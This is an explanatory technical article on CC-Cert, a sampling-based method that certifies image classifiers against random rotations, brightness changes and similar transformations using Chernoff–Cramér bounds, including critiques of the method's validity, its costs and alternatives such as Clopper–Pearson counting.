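# CC-Cert: certifying neural networks against random input transformations with Chernoff–Cramér bounds

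## What the certificate claims

CC-Cert is a method for certifying image classifiers against random changes to their input. For one image and one kind of change, such as a rotation of up to 10° in either direction, it computes an upper bound on the probability that a random change of that kind makes the classifier answer wrongly. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2022) presented the method in *CC-CERT* at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. CC stands for Chernoff and Cramér, after the inequality used to derive the bound.

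Here, a classifier is a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities, which are non-negative numbers, one for each class, that add up to one. It predicts the class with the highest probability. A semantic transformation changes an image without changing its meaning (a dog rotated by 5° is still a dog) and depends on only a few parameters. A rotation has one parameter, the angle. A brightness change also has one, so the two together have two. Pixel noise has many more because every pixel value can change independently, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values.

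Small semantic transformations can change a classifier's answer. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30° and compared accuracy at a random angle with accuracy at the worst of 31 equally spaced angles, where an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right at all 31. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in a thousand classes (ImageNet).

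| Classifier | No rotation | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images | 90.02% | 91.14% | 76.33% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |

Training against small pixel noise did not help, as the CIFAR-10 model trained this way scored 20.98% at the worst angle, slightly below the standard model. The angles that fool a classifier also tend to lie in separate intervals across the range, so a classifier that is correct at −10° and +10° may still be wrong at angles between them.

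Newer models have a related weakness. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that multimodal models, which take both images and text, often fail to recognise an image as the same after it is rotated by 10° to 90°. This result does not carry over directly to classifiers under small tilts, because the models were tested on matching images and most of the angles were larger.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

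Write $x$ for the image, $c$ for its correct class, $\theta$ for the parameters of the transformation, $\Theta$ for the set of allowed values, $T_\theta(x)$ for the transformed image and $p_k$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. Worst-case robustness at $x$ means that the answer is right for every allowed value:

$$\arg\max_k \, p_k(T_\theta(x)) = c \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

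Much of the literature calls this adversarial robustness. The definition in *CC-Cert* (2021), the preprint of the AAAI paper, is weaker. It asks for the right answer with high probability when the parameters are random:

$$\Pr_{\theta \sim \mu}\big[\arg\max_k \, p_k(T_\theta(x)) = c\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The certificate claims probabilistic robustness for a given input. When the angle or brightness shift is drawn at random from the parameter distribution $\mu$, the probability that the network misclassifies the transformed input is at most the failure threshold $\varepsilon$.

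*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the subject, compares the classifier's answer on the transformed input with its answer on the original, while other papers compare it with the true label. The two definitions are equivalent for any image that the classifier gets right before the transformation. If the classifier gets the original image wrong, it can be stable simply by giving the same wrong answer on every transformed version, so an assessor should check the untransformed answer first.

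Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness for every distribution on $\Theta$ and every $\varepsilon$, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the allowed angles run from −10° to 10°, $\mu$ is uniform, and the classifier fails only on one interval 0.001° wide. A random angle then causes a failure with probability 0.001 / 20 = 0.00005, so the input meets the definition of probabilistic robustness with $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001. But anyone who can choose the angle can make the classifier fail every time.

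Finding that interval takes 20,000 tries on average by guessing angles at random, or at most 20,001 by stepping through the range in increments of 0.001°. Someone with a private copy of the model can run all of those steps before submitting anything. The 31-angle grid of Engstrom and colleagues, with 2° between neighbours, would almost certainly miss the interval.

The definition is still demanding at this threshold. It allows the classifier to fail on a total of 0.002° out of 20°, whether the failing angles are contiguous or scattered. A classifier that is right at 99% of angles on every image would have an average accuracy of 99% under random rotation, but none of its images would meet the definition.

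With more transformation parameters, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a failing region to span a larger fraction of each parameter's range. If rotation and brightness are independent and uniform, a failing region that spans 1% of each range has probability 0.0001. With three such parameters, a region with the same probability can span about 4.6% of each range. Two certificates with equal thresholds can therefore allow failing regions of quite different widths if one covers a rotation and the other a combination of changes.

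### The choice of distribution

The failure probability of 0.00005 holds only if the angle is uniformly distributed. Suppose that a camera's mount is slightly crooked, so that the tilt of its pictures is normally distributed with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.01°. If the failing interval lies at 3°, the failure probability is about 4%, some 800 times higher, even though the network, the image and the range of angles are the same.

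An assessor can calculate how much such a change weakens the guarantee. If the density of angles in use never exceeds $M$ times the density used for the certificate, the failure probability in use is at most $M\varepsilon$. Angles spread uniformly over ±2° instead of ±10° have five times the density, so a certified bound of 0.0001 rises to 0.0005. For the crooked camera, $M$ is about 800 and the bound rises to 8%, which is probably too weak to be useful.

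If $M$ has no limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that, in general, minimising the probability of a right answer over all distributions on the allowed set, including those that put all their weight on one point, gives worst-case robustness again. For a single image, this is because the distribution concentrated on any failing value gives a success probability of zero, while if there are no failing values, every distribution gives a probability of one.

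### Two probabilities in one certificate

A CC-Cert result involves two random draws, each with its own probability. The failure threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to the transformation that the image will undergo. The error probability of the method is the chance that the sample of transformations the assessor used to compute the bound made it come out too low.

If the failing interval widens to 0.01°, the true failure probability is 0.0005, five times the threshold, and the input should not get a certificate. But 1,000 random angles have a 61% chance of all missing the interval. CC-Cert uses how far the class probabilities move, not just the number of wrong answers, so near misses on either side of the interval can raise the bound, though they may be too few or too mild to do so. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), which uses CC-Cert to certify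 its networks, points out that the sampled estimate can be too high or too low, and that a low estimate is the dangerous error because it can lead to a false certificate.

More sampling can reduce the probability that the bound is wrong, but not the probability that the classifier fails, which depends on the classifier, the image and $\mu$. The evaluation protocol in *CC-Cert* separates the two and puts the chance that the bound holds at 1 − (1/2)³⁰, which leaves an error probability of about one in a billion. That figure depends on a condition about how widely the sampled averages scatter, which a given run may not meet. Even when the condition is met, the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier fails. The classifier may still fail on one in 10,000 random rotations of an image certified at $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001.

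### Where the method came from

The use of a failure probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict predates CC-Cert. Wang and colleagues credit the first formal definition to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018). The definition uses a network, a function that indicates whether an input violates the desired property, and an "input model", meaning a distribution over inputs. It measures robustness as the probability of a violation under that distribution. Most later estimators assumed random pixel noise. Of the 15 papers in Zhao's list, only two, including CC-Cert, treat semantic transformations of images.

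Four of CC-Cert's six authors worked at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology in Moscow, and the other two at Lomonosov Moscow State University and Huawei's Moscow research centre. They wanted to certify an existing model as a black box, without changing how it makes predictions. An assessor only needs to submit images and read off class probabilities. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, replaces the classifier with a vote over perturbed inputs, and a deterministic verifier needs the network's weights. Because CC-Cert treats the model as a black box, it also works with any transformation that a program can apply at random.

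CC-Cert makes a weaker claim than a worst-case certificate would, and leaves worst-case analysis to future work. Its abstract describes the result as the probability of failure "if the attack is sampled from a certain distribution". The word "attack" is easy to misread here, because someone who draws one angle from a distribution fixed in advance, and accepts the result, is hardly an attacker in a security engineer's sense.

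Pautov (2025) gave a more modest account in a later lecture to machine-learning students, *Доказательства в машинном обучении* ("Proofs in Machine Learning"). He described the task as assessing a fixed network against a parametric perturbation of a known type, then used that description as an example of how narrow such results are. Some of the CC-Cert authors had already moved towards worst-case guarantees in *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023), which certifies smoothed classifiers against semantic transformations.

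### When the random question is the right one

Random transformations are worth studying because inputs can change without anyone trying to cause a failure, as when a camera shakes, the light changes or a sensor adds noise. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in such benign settings, and that keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough for safety. Engineers of safety-critical systems already reason this way. For the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they state a probability of failure per demand and do not require it to be zero.

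Webb and colleagues also argue that a network recognising objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, and that even if it were, it would probably be too large for a formal proof. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it, and knowing that a counterexample exists does not help much with that decision.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues show how little the worst-case answer can distinguish. They tested four standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel noise of up to 16/255 of the brightness range. Against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the share of originally correct answers that survived was between 0.00% and 0.01% for all four. Under uniform random noise it ranged from 93.36% to 97.21%, which at least lets a buyer rank them. (These are averages over images and concern pixel noise, so they do not predict how many images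 would pass CC-Cert.)

The same experiment also supports the other side. One of the four classifiers, a ResNet18, kept 97.21% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 95.28% under Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues then trained a small model to find a noise distribution that was bad for this classifier, and the figure fell to 76.29%. Changing the distribution was enough to cause this drop, without an attacker picking individual perturbations. They note that an assessor rarely knows the noise distribution in practice. Real noise may even depend on the image, as when a sensor is noisier in dark regions.

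A certificate for random transformations does not cover an adversary who picks the worst one, and Zhao's guide likewise assigns worst-case robustness to malicious settings and security. Robustness to random changes does not guarantee worst-case robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods across 229 models and found that training on worst-case examples usually improved robustness to random noise as well, while methods aimed at random noise did not preserve worst-case robustness. The certificate is still relevant to a crude attacker who submits random variations until one works. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, this attacker needs at least 10,000 attempts on average, so whether the certificate offers protection depends on how many attempts the system permits.

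Which of the two questions applies depends on who or what sets the parameters. The crooked camera's engineer can measure its tilt over a few weeks and certify against the measured distribution, which is roughly what Zhao recommends when asking that perturbation distributions follow the conditions of actual use. A website that screens pictures uploaded by strangers can also measure past uploads, but the next uploader can rotate a picture by any angle.

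## Computing the certificate and its cost

To certify one image, an assessor runs the classifier on the original and on several thousand randomly transformed copies, and measures how much the class probabilities change for each copy. Algorithm 1 in *CC-Cert* uses these changes to compute an upper bound on the failure probability. The image is certified if the bound is below the failure threshold $\varepsilon$ and the classifier labels the original correctly.

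### Half-margin and discrepancy

The first run, on the original image, gives the half-margin. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest class probabilities, then

$$d = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

A classifier that gives three classes the probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has a half-margin of 0.325.

The assessor then draws $n$ values $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ from the parameter distribution, transforms the image with each, and runs the classifier on the copies. The discrepancy of copy $i$ is the largest change in any class probability:

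$$Z_i = \max_k \big| p_k(x) - p_k(T_{\theta_i}(x)) \big|.$$

If a small rotation moves the three probabilities to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the changes are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, so $Z$ is 0.10.

(Anyone coding this from the published pseudocode should watch the order of the classes. The pseudocode computes $d$ from the first two entries of the probability vector, which works only if the entries run from largest to smallest. $Z$ has to compare the classes in their original order.)

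By Lemma 1, the predicted class cannot change if $Z < d$. In that case, the transformation lowers the probability of the predicted class by less than $d$ and raises that of any other class by less than $d$, so the gap between them shrinks by less than $2d = p_1 - p_2$. The predicted class led every other class by at least $p_1 - p_2$ before the transformation, so it still leads afterwards.

$Z$ can exceed the half-margin $d$ even when the answer stays the same. If the probabilities go from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, then $Z$ is 0.40 and $d$ is 0.325. This can also happen when the classifier becomes more confident. An image with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 has a half-margin of 0.05, and a brightness change that lifts the top class to 0.90 gives a $Z$ of 0.40. Harmless changes like these can raise the bound, but they cannot make it too low. For an image that the classifier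 gets right, the probability of a wrong answer is at most $\Pr(Z \ge d)$, and the rest of the method bounds this probability.

### The Chernoff–Cramér bound

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. For a non-negative random quantity $W$ and any $a > 0$,

$$\Pr(W \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[W]}{a}.$$

This holds because $W$ is at least $a$ whenever the event happens and at least zero otherwise, so its mean is at least $a \Pr(W \ge a)$.

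Applied directly to $Z$, the inequality is weak. With an average discrepancy of 0.10 and a half-margin of 0.325, it gives a failure probability of at most 0.31. The Chernoff–Cramér method applies it to $\exp(tZ)$ instead, where the temperature $t$ is any positive number. The exponential function is increasing, so $Z \ge d$ exactly when $\exp(tZ) \ge \exp(td)$, and therefore

$$\Pr(Z \ge d) = \Pr\big(e^{tZ} \ge e^{td}\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}.$$

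At $t = 20$, a discrepancy of 0.10 contributes about 7 to the mean in the numerator, while the denominator is 665. The bound is small when discrepancies near or above $d$ are rare. It holds for every positive $t$, so the assessor can search for the $t$ that minimizes it.

The true mean of $\exp(tZ)$ is unknown, so the assessor replaces it with the average over the $n$ draws:

$$Y(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{t(Z_i - d)}.$$

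One repetition of the algorithm computes $Y(t)$ for each temperature on a fixed list and keeps the smallest value.

### One repetition by hand

Take the classifier above, with $d$ = 0.325, and suppose that four random rotations give discrepancies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15.

| | $t$ = 10 | $t$ = 20 | $t$ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{tZ}$ for $Z$ = 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| $e^{tZ}$ for $Z$ = 0.10 (two draws) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 54.60 |
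| $e^{tZ}$ for $Z$ = 0.15 | 4.48 | 20.09 | 403.43 |
| Mean of the four draws | 2.89 | 9.40 | 130.00 |
| $e^{td}$ | 25.79 | 665.14 | 442,413 |
| Mean divided by $e^{td}$ | 0.112 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |

With only these three temperatures on the list, the repetition returns 0.0003. Four draws produced that figure.

Suppose a second repetition gives the same discrepancies except that the last one is 0.30, still just under $d$. The three values are now 0.263, 0.158 and 0.092, so this repetition returns 0.092. That is about 300 times the first result, although no rotation in either set changed the network's prediction.

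### Repetitions and the error probability

To guard against a sample mean that falls below the true mean, *CC-Cert* runs $k$ independent repetitions and takes the largest result. It then divides that result by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which raises it further. With $\delta$ = 0.9, the two repetitions above would give 0.092 / 0.9, or about 0.10. The algorithm caps the final bound, $\hat b$, at 1.

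Theorem 1 limits the error probability of the method. Write $C$ for the coefficient of variation of $\exp(tZ)$, its standard deviation divided by its mean. Then

$$\Pr\left(\hat b < \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]}{e^{td}}\right) < \left(\frac{1}{1 + n(1-\delta)^2 / C^2}\right)^{k}.$$

The theorem assumes that $\exp(tZ)$ has a positively skewed density, meaning one with a long right tail, and that $C$ is near 1. It also assumes that $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, which is true of any absolute difference between two probabilities.

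The proof rests on an inequality that *CC-Cert* attributes to Paley and Zygmund. If a positive random quantity $W$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$\Pr(W < \delta m) \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-\delta)^2 m^2}.$$

This too follows from Markov's inequality. For any $u \ge 0$, the event $W < \delta m$ means that $m - W + u$ exceeds $(1-\delta)m + u$. Squaring both sides and applying the inequality shows that this event has probability at most $(s^2 + u^2) / ((1-\delta)m + u)^2$, and choosing $u = s^2 / ((1-\delta)m)$ gives the stated form.

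Let $W$ be the average of $\exp(tZ)$ over $n$ independent draws. Its mean is the true mean of $\exp(tZ)$, and its variance is the variance of a single draw divided by $n$. Substituting these and dividing top and bottom by the variance gives $1 / (1 + n(1-\delta)^2/C^2)$ for one repetition. For the final bound to be too low, all $k$ averages must fall below $\delta$ times the true mean. The repetitions are independent, so their probabilities multiply, giving the power of $k$.

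*CC-Cert* lists $n$ = 200, $k$ = 30 and $\delta$ = 0.9 as the settings for all its experiments. With $C$ = 1, each repetition gives a value that is too low with probability at most 1/3, so the probability that all 30 do is at most (1/3)³⁰, or about 5 in 10¹⁵. The evaluation protocol uses the larger figure of (1/2)³⁰, which comes from a remark after the theorem that each repetition's value is too low less than half the time once $n$ exceeds $C^2/(1-\delta)^2$, which is 100 here.

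The algebra depends on $C$, which the assessor does not know in advance, but not on positive skew. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) estimate $C$ from the samples and use a single temperature for all repetitions, whereas Algorithm 1 uses a new one each time.

### Choosing the settings

The parameter distribution determines which transformations the certificate covers. A wider range usually produces more large discrepancies and a higher bound. For CIFAR-10, *CC-Cert* rotates images by up to 10° either way, shifts them by up to 20% of their width and changes brightness or contrast by up to 40%. For MNIST, the limits are 50°, 30% and 50%. An assessor also has to specify the distribution within each range and how the program applies each change. The rotations in *CC-Cert* fill the empty corners with zeros and blend neighbouring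 pixels, so a certificate covers images with blank corners, which a tilted camera would not produce. The assessor also has to fix the order of combined changes, because each step blends the pixels again.

The other sampling settings trade the error probability against cost or tightness. The error limits below follow from the theorem when $C$ is 1.

| $n$ | $k$ | $\delta$ | Transformed copies | Division by $\delta$ raises the bound by | Error probability at most |
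|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 0.9 | 6,000 | 11% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 200 | 30 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 100% | 6 × 10⁻⁵² |
| 200 | 30 | 0.99 | 6,000 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 6,000 | 11% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 11% | 0.001 |

Raising $\delta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the bound by about 10% but makes the guarantee almost worthless. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.5 doubles the bound, and only reduces an error probability that was already tiny. So 0.9 seems a sensible compromise, at least if $C$ really is near 1.

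A larger $n$ brings each average closer to the true mean. For the same number of copies, a larger $k$ reduces the error probability much faster, as the fourth row shows. At a fixed temperature, however, it also loosens the bound, because the largest of many noisy averages, each over few draws, tends to lie well above the true mean. With one draw per repetition, the result depends only on the largest discrepancy.

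Trying more temperatures takes almost no extra computation, because the same discrepancies serve for all of them. Since $Z$ is never negative, $Y(t)$ is never below $\exp(-td)$, so a low temperature cannot give a small bound however stable the classifier is. With $\delta$ = 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001, the temperature must be at least 29 for the classifier in the example, and at least 19 even for one with the largest possible half-margin, 0.5. If every sampled $Z$ is below $d$, the computed value keeps falling as $t$ rises, so the highest temperature tried gives the smallest value. If some $Z$ is above $d$, the value eventually rises again, and the best temperature is usually between the lowest and highest tried.

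*CC-Cert* uses 500 evenly spaced temperatures from 0.0001 to 10,000. Taken literally, this means they are about 20 apart, with none between 0.0001 and 20. The largest temperatures can also cause overflow. With $d$ = 0.325 and $t$ = 10,000, the denominator is $\exp(3250)$, but double-precision arithmetic overflows just above $\exp(709)$. Subtracting $d$ from $Z$ before taking the exponential, as in the formula for $Y(t)$ above, avoids dividing infinity by infinity.

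### What a run costs

At the standard settings, the classifier runs on 200 × 30 = 6,000 transformed copies of each image, plus the original. *CC-Cert* tests 500 images in each experiment, which takes about 3 million runs. Its illustration of the evaluation protocol, on CIFAR-10 with brightness changes, uses $n$ = 20,000 instead of 200, which takes about 600,000 runs per image. Anyone reproducing a result therefore needs to know which setting it used.

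The reported running times on one Tesla V100 graphics processor are 30 to 1,000 seconds for MNIST and 60 to 2,000 seconds for CIFAR-10, depending on how complex the transformation is. It is unclear whether these times are per image or per batch, because Algorithm 1 handles a single input but, according to a footnote, the code runs on batches. If they are per image, 500 CIFAR-10 images take between 8 hours and 12 days. If they are per batch, the total could be far smaller. Running 6,000 passes in 2,000 seconds for one image would mean processing three small images per second, which is very slow for a V100. The per-batch reading is therefore more plausible, unless the transformation itself took most of the time. An assessor planning a run would get a better estimate by timing a few images on their own hardware.

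The number of transformation parameters does not appear in Theorem 1, so rotation combined with a brightness change and a shift needs the same 6,000 copies as rotation alone, as long as $C$ stays the same. The only extra computation is applying the added changes. A grid grows quickly with the number of parameters, and 20 values for each of three parameters already make 8,000 combinations. The size of the network affects only the time for each pass. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) found the same pattern with a related sampling certificate in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*. The number of samples their certificate requires does not depend on the network's depth or width, and forward passes take up most of the computing time.

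*CC-Cert* claims to reduce computation mainly by using fewer samples. The obvious alternative is to count wrong answers among randomly transformed copies of the input and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. If there are no wrong answers, this method needs about 30,000 copies to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001. Matching an error probability of (1/3)³⁰ takes about 330,000. Anderson and Sojoudi's certificate, which also requires every sampled copy to be classified correctly, needs about 250,000 for the same threshold and an error probability of 0.00001.

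CC-Cert can return bounds below 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 copies. *CC-Cert* attributes this advantage over counting wrong answers to the extra information in $Z$. But 6,000 copies without a failure cannot alone rule out a failure probability of 0.0001, so the smaller bound also depends on the theorem's assumptions about the distribution of $\exp(tZ)$.

### A recent run on larger images

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, from January 2026, uses CC-Cert to evaluate C-SAM, a training method that removes a large share of a network's weights so that the network fits on a small device, while trying to keep its answers stable. The evaluation sets $n$ = 100, $k$ = 10 and $\delta$ = 0.9, so each image needs 1,000 copies, a sixth of the original number.

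One of CC-Cert's tests uses CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, and the classifier has to identify the person. A generative model makes the face smile, and one parameter controls the strength of the smile. The other tests place flowers in front of a sunrise, again with a generative model, and add fog to CIFAR-10 pictures.

The results are given as probabilistically certified accuracy (PCA), the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the bound is below $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Each figure is based on 100 test images. The network is a ResNet18 with half of its weights removed by C-SAM. Both versions were also trained on a smaller or larger number of transformed images.

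| Test | Transformed training images | Unpruned network | C-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smile | 1,000 | 66% | 74% |
| Faces, smile | 4,000 | 71% | 74% |
| Flowers, sunrise | 1,000 | 84% | 88% |
| Flowers, sunrise | 4,000 | 81% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 10,000 | 80% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 20,000 | 86% | 82% |

On faces, C-SAM has a PCA of 74% against 66%, with a network half the size, but the gain is uncertain because only 100 images were used. With that many images, a PCA of 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the two networks were tested on separate random samples, the 8-point difference has a margin of about 13 and could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same 100 images, the comparison could be sharper, but that depends on how many images passed with one network and failed with the other, which the totals do not show. With more training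 images, the gap falls to 3 points. The largest difference in the table is on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, where the unpruned network scores 20 points higher.

Using fewer copies also makes each certificate less reliable. Even with $C$ = 1, the error probability for one image can be as high as (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Over 100 images, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach about 9%. At the original settings, that chance is below 1 in 100 billion for 500 images.

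## Testing whether the bound is valid and tight

A bound is valid if the true failure probability does not exceed it, and tight if it is not much higher than that probability. Tightness only matters if the bound is valid, since a computed bound of zero would look tighter than any other even if the true probability were higher.

### PCA against accuracy on a grid

*CC-Cert* tests its bounds on 500 images per experiment by comparing PCA with empirical robust accuracy (ERA), the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at all 20 points of a grid of parameter values. For brightness changes on CIFAR-10, a plain model has an ERA of 58.4%, and its PCA is 47.8% at $\varepsilon$ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 55.2% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001. For contrast changes, ERA is 91.6% and PCA is 69.6% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.0001. For scaling combined with brightness, PCA (10.4%) is slightly higher than ERA (10.2%).

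A PCA close to ERA does not show that the bounds are valid. If the 20 points are evenly spaced, each gap covers about 5% of the range, and a classifier can fail across almost all of one gap while the image still counts towards ERA. Its failure probability is then nearly 0.05, or almost 500 times the threshold of 0.0001. A method that certified every image the classifier gets right on the grid would have a PCA equal to ERA without having a valid bound.

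The 10.4% and 10.2% correspond to 52 and 51 images, so at least one image was certified even though the classifier fails on it at a grid point. This is not necessarily an error, because the failure might occupy only a small corner of the grid, where both parameters are near their limits. A corner spanning 1% of each range has a probability of just 0.0001. To check, an assessor can list the certified images that fail on the grid and test the classifier on each with a few hundred thousand random parameter draws.

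The contrast result has the opposite problem, with at least 110 images passing the grid without getting a certificate. We can't tell from the two totals whether the classifier fails between grid points or the bound is loose. Lemma 1 is one source of looseness, because the discrepancy $Z$ can reach the half-margin $d$ without changing the classifier's answer. If that happens at 1% of contrast settings, $\Pr(Z \ge d)$ is at least 0.01, and no amount of sampling can produce a valid bound of 0.0001 from $Z$. Counting the wrong answers among the copies already drawn would distinguish the two explanations without running the classifier again.

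### One draw decides

At the standard settings ($n$ = 200, $k$ = 30, $\delta$ = 0.9), whether an image passes at 0.0001 depends almost entirely on whether any of the 6,000 draws has $Z \ge d$. A single such draw adds at least 1 to the sum in $Y(t)$ at any temperature. The average over 200 draws is then at least 1/200, so the final bound is at least 1/(200 × 0.9), or about 0.0056, which is too high to certify the image at 0.0001.

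If every sampled $Z$ is below $d$, the bound falls towards zero as $t$ grows, no matter how few samples are drawn. At $t = 10{,}000$, the highest temperature on the published list, the bound is below 0.0001 if the largest sampled $Z$ is at least 0.001 below $d$. A gap of 0.0023 is enough for a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

This does not fit the published results. With that list, an image could pass at 0.0001 and fail at 10⁻¹⁰ only if its largest sampled $Z$ were within 0.0023 of $d$. But in the brightness experiment, 37 more of the 500 images pass at 0.0001 than at 10⁻¹⁰, far more than one would expect in such a narrow range. A lower maximum temperature would explain the difference. With a maximum of 50, for example, a gap of 0.19 between the largest $Z$ and $d$ would guarantee a pass at 0.0001, but a pass at 10⁻¹⁰ could require a gap of up to 0.46. *CC-Cert* mentions a code repository in a footnote but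 doesn't give its address, so it is unclear which temperatures produced the table.

### A failure that the sample misses

A made-up example, which is not from the CC-Cert paper, shows what can go wrong. A classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so $d$ is 0.4. One random rotation in 10,000 moves all the probability to the third class, which makes $Z$ equal to 1. The other rotations change nothing, so $Z$ is 0 for them.

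The true failure probability is 0.0001. With the true mean of $\exp(tZ)$ in place of a sample average, the Chernoff–Cramér bound is

$$\big(0.9999 + 0.0001\,e^{t}\big)\,e^{-0.4t},$$

which is smallest at $t$ near 8.8. The sampled version behaves quite differently.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.0001 |
| Exact Chernoff–Cramér bound, best temperature | 0.049 |
| Sampled bound if 6,000 draws miss the failure (55% of runs) | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ |
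| Sampled bound if one draw hits it, best temperature | 0.26 |

The 55% is the chance of seeing no failures in 6,000 rotations, 0.9999 to the power of 6,000. In those runs the program returns a bound of effectively zero for a classifier that fails once in 10,000 rotations, and the image passes at a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ even though its true failure probability is a million times higher. The exact bound would not justify a certificate at 0.0001 either, because it is about 500 times too high. The sampled bound falls below 0.0001 only at temperatures above about 23, where the exact bound is over 100 and therefore useless.

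This example is consistent with Theorem 1 but violates its assumption that the coefficient of variation $C$ of $\exp(tZ)$ is near 1. $C$ is about 40 at the best temperature and about 100 at high temperatures. With $C$ = 100, each repetition can come out too low with probability 0.9998, and all 30 can with probability 0.99. The theorem therefore allows an error probability of about 99%, compared with 5 in 10¹⁵ when $C$ = 1.

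A second gap between the theorem and the algorithm is that the theorem holds for a temperature fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm picks a separate one in each repetition after seeing the draws. If all repetitions shared a temperature from the list of 500, an assessor could multiply the error probability by 500 and, with $C$ near 1 throughout, still have about 2 in 10¹². That correction fails when each repetition has its own temperature, because multiplying a one-in-three chance by 500 gives a number above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A simple fix is to choose the temperature on a first batch of copies and compute the bound on fresh ones. The theorem then applies, but the assessor still needs to know $C$.

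### Counting wrong answers

A Clopper–Pearson interval needs only independent draws. Its upper limit is the largest failure probability under which a count as low as the observed one would still have a stated chance, such as 5%. For $m$ draws without a failure, the limit $u$ solves

$$(1-u)^m = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

For 6,000 draws with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.0005. One failure in 6,000 raises it to about 0.0008, a much smaller increase than CC-Cert's, which goes from nearly zero to above 0.0056. In the made-up example, an assessor who saw no failures in 6,000 draws would correctly report a failure probability of at most 0.0005.

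This makes the C-SAM results look weaker. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* also assumes that $C$ is about 1, and it uses 10 repetitions of 100 transformed copies of each image. A single draw with $Z \ge d$ then raises the bound to at least 0.011, so an image can pass at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 only if $Z < d$ in all 1,000 draws. Based on that count alone, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that $Z \ge d$ is 0.003, three times the threshold.

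*CC-Cert* attributes its smaller bounds to the extra information in $Z$. That information can justify them when the assessor knows something about the network that rules out rare, unseen jumps. Suppose no class probability can change by more than 1 per degree of rotation, and the recorded angles leave no point in the range more than 0.02° from a draw, as 6,000 uniform draws over 20° usually do. Then $Z$ at any angle is at most 0.02 above its value at the nearest draw. If every sampled $Z$ is more than 0.02 below $d$, the answer cannot change anywhere in the range, which is a worst-case guarantee that a count could not provide. But an assessor who treats the classifier as a black box has no such limit on the rate of change.

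Another sampling method, *PRoA* (2022), tests classifiers against changes such as rotation. It uses an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded quantities can stray from its mean. The adaptive version stays valid when the assessor checks the result repeatedly and stops early. The possible verdicts are that probabilistic robustness holds, does not hold or cannot be verified. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that rare events vary little. Even its ordinary form needs about 150 million draws without a failure to bound the failure probability at 0.0001 with 95% confidence, against 30,000 for Clopper–Pearson. PRoA is therefore better suited to thresholds of a few per cent.

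Rare-event sampling directs the search towards failures. Webb and colleagues used a form of it called adaptive multi-level splitting. Wang and colleagues explain that this method breaks the problem of estimating a tiny probability into several easier ones. It starts with random perturbations, keeps those closest to causing a failure, makes new ones by changing the survivors slightly at random, and repeats. If a tenth survive at each of ten levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻¹⁰. Zhao lists a later variant, "last particle" simulation, as more efficient. Both methods need near misses to guide them to failures. The made-up example has none, because $Z$ jumps straight from 0 to 1, so splitting could miss the failure too.

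### Estimating the coefficient of variation

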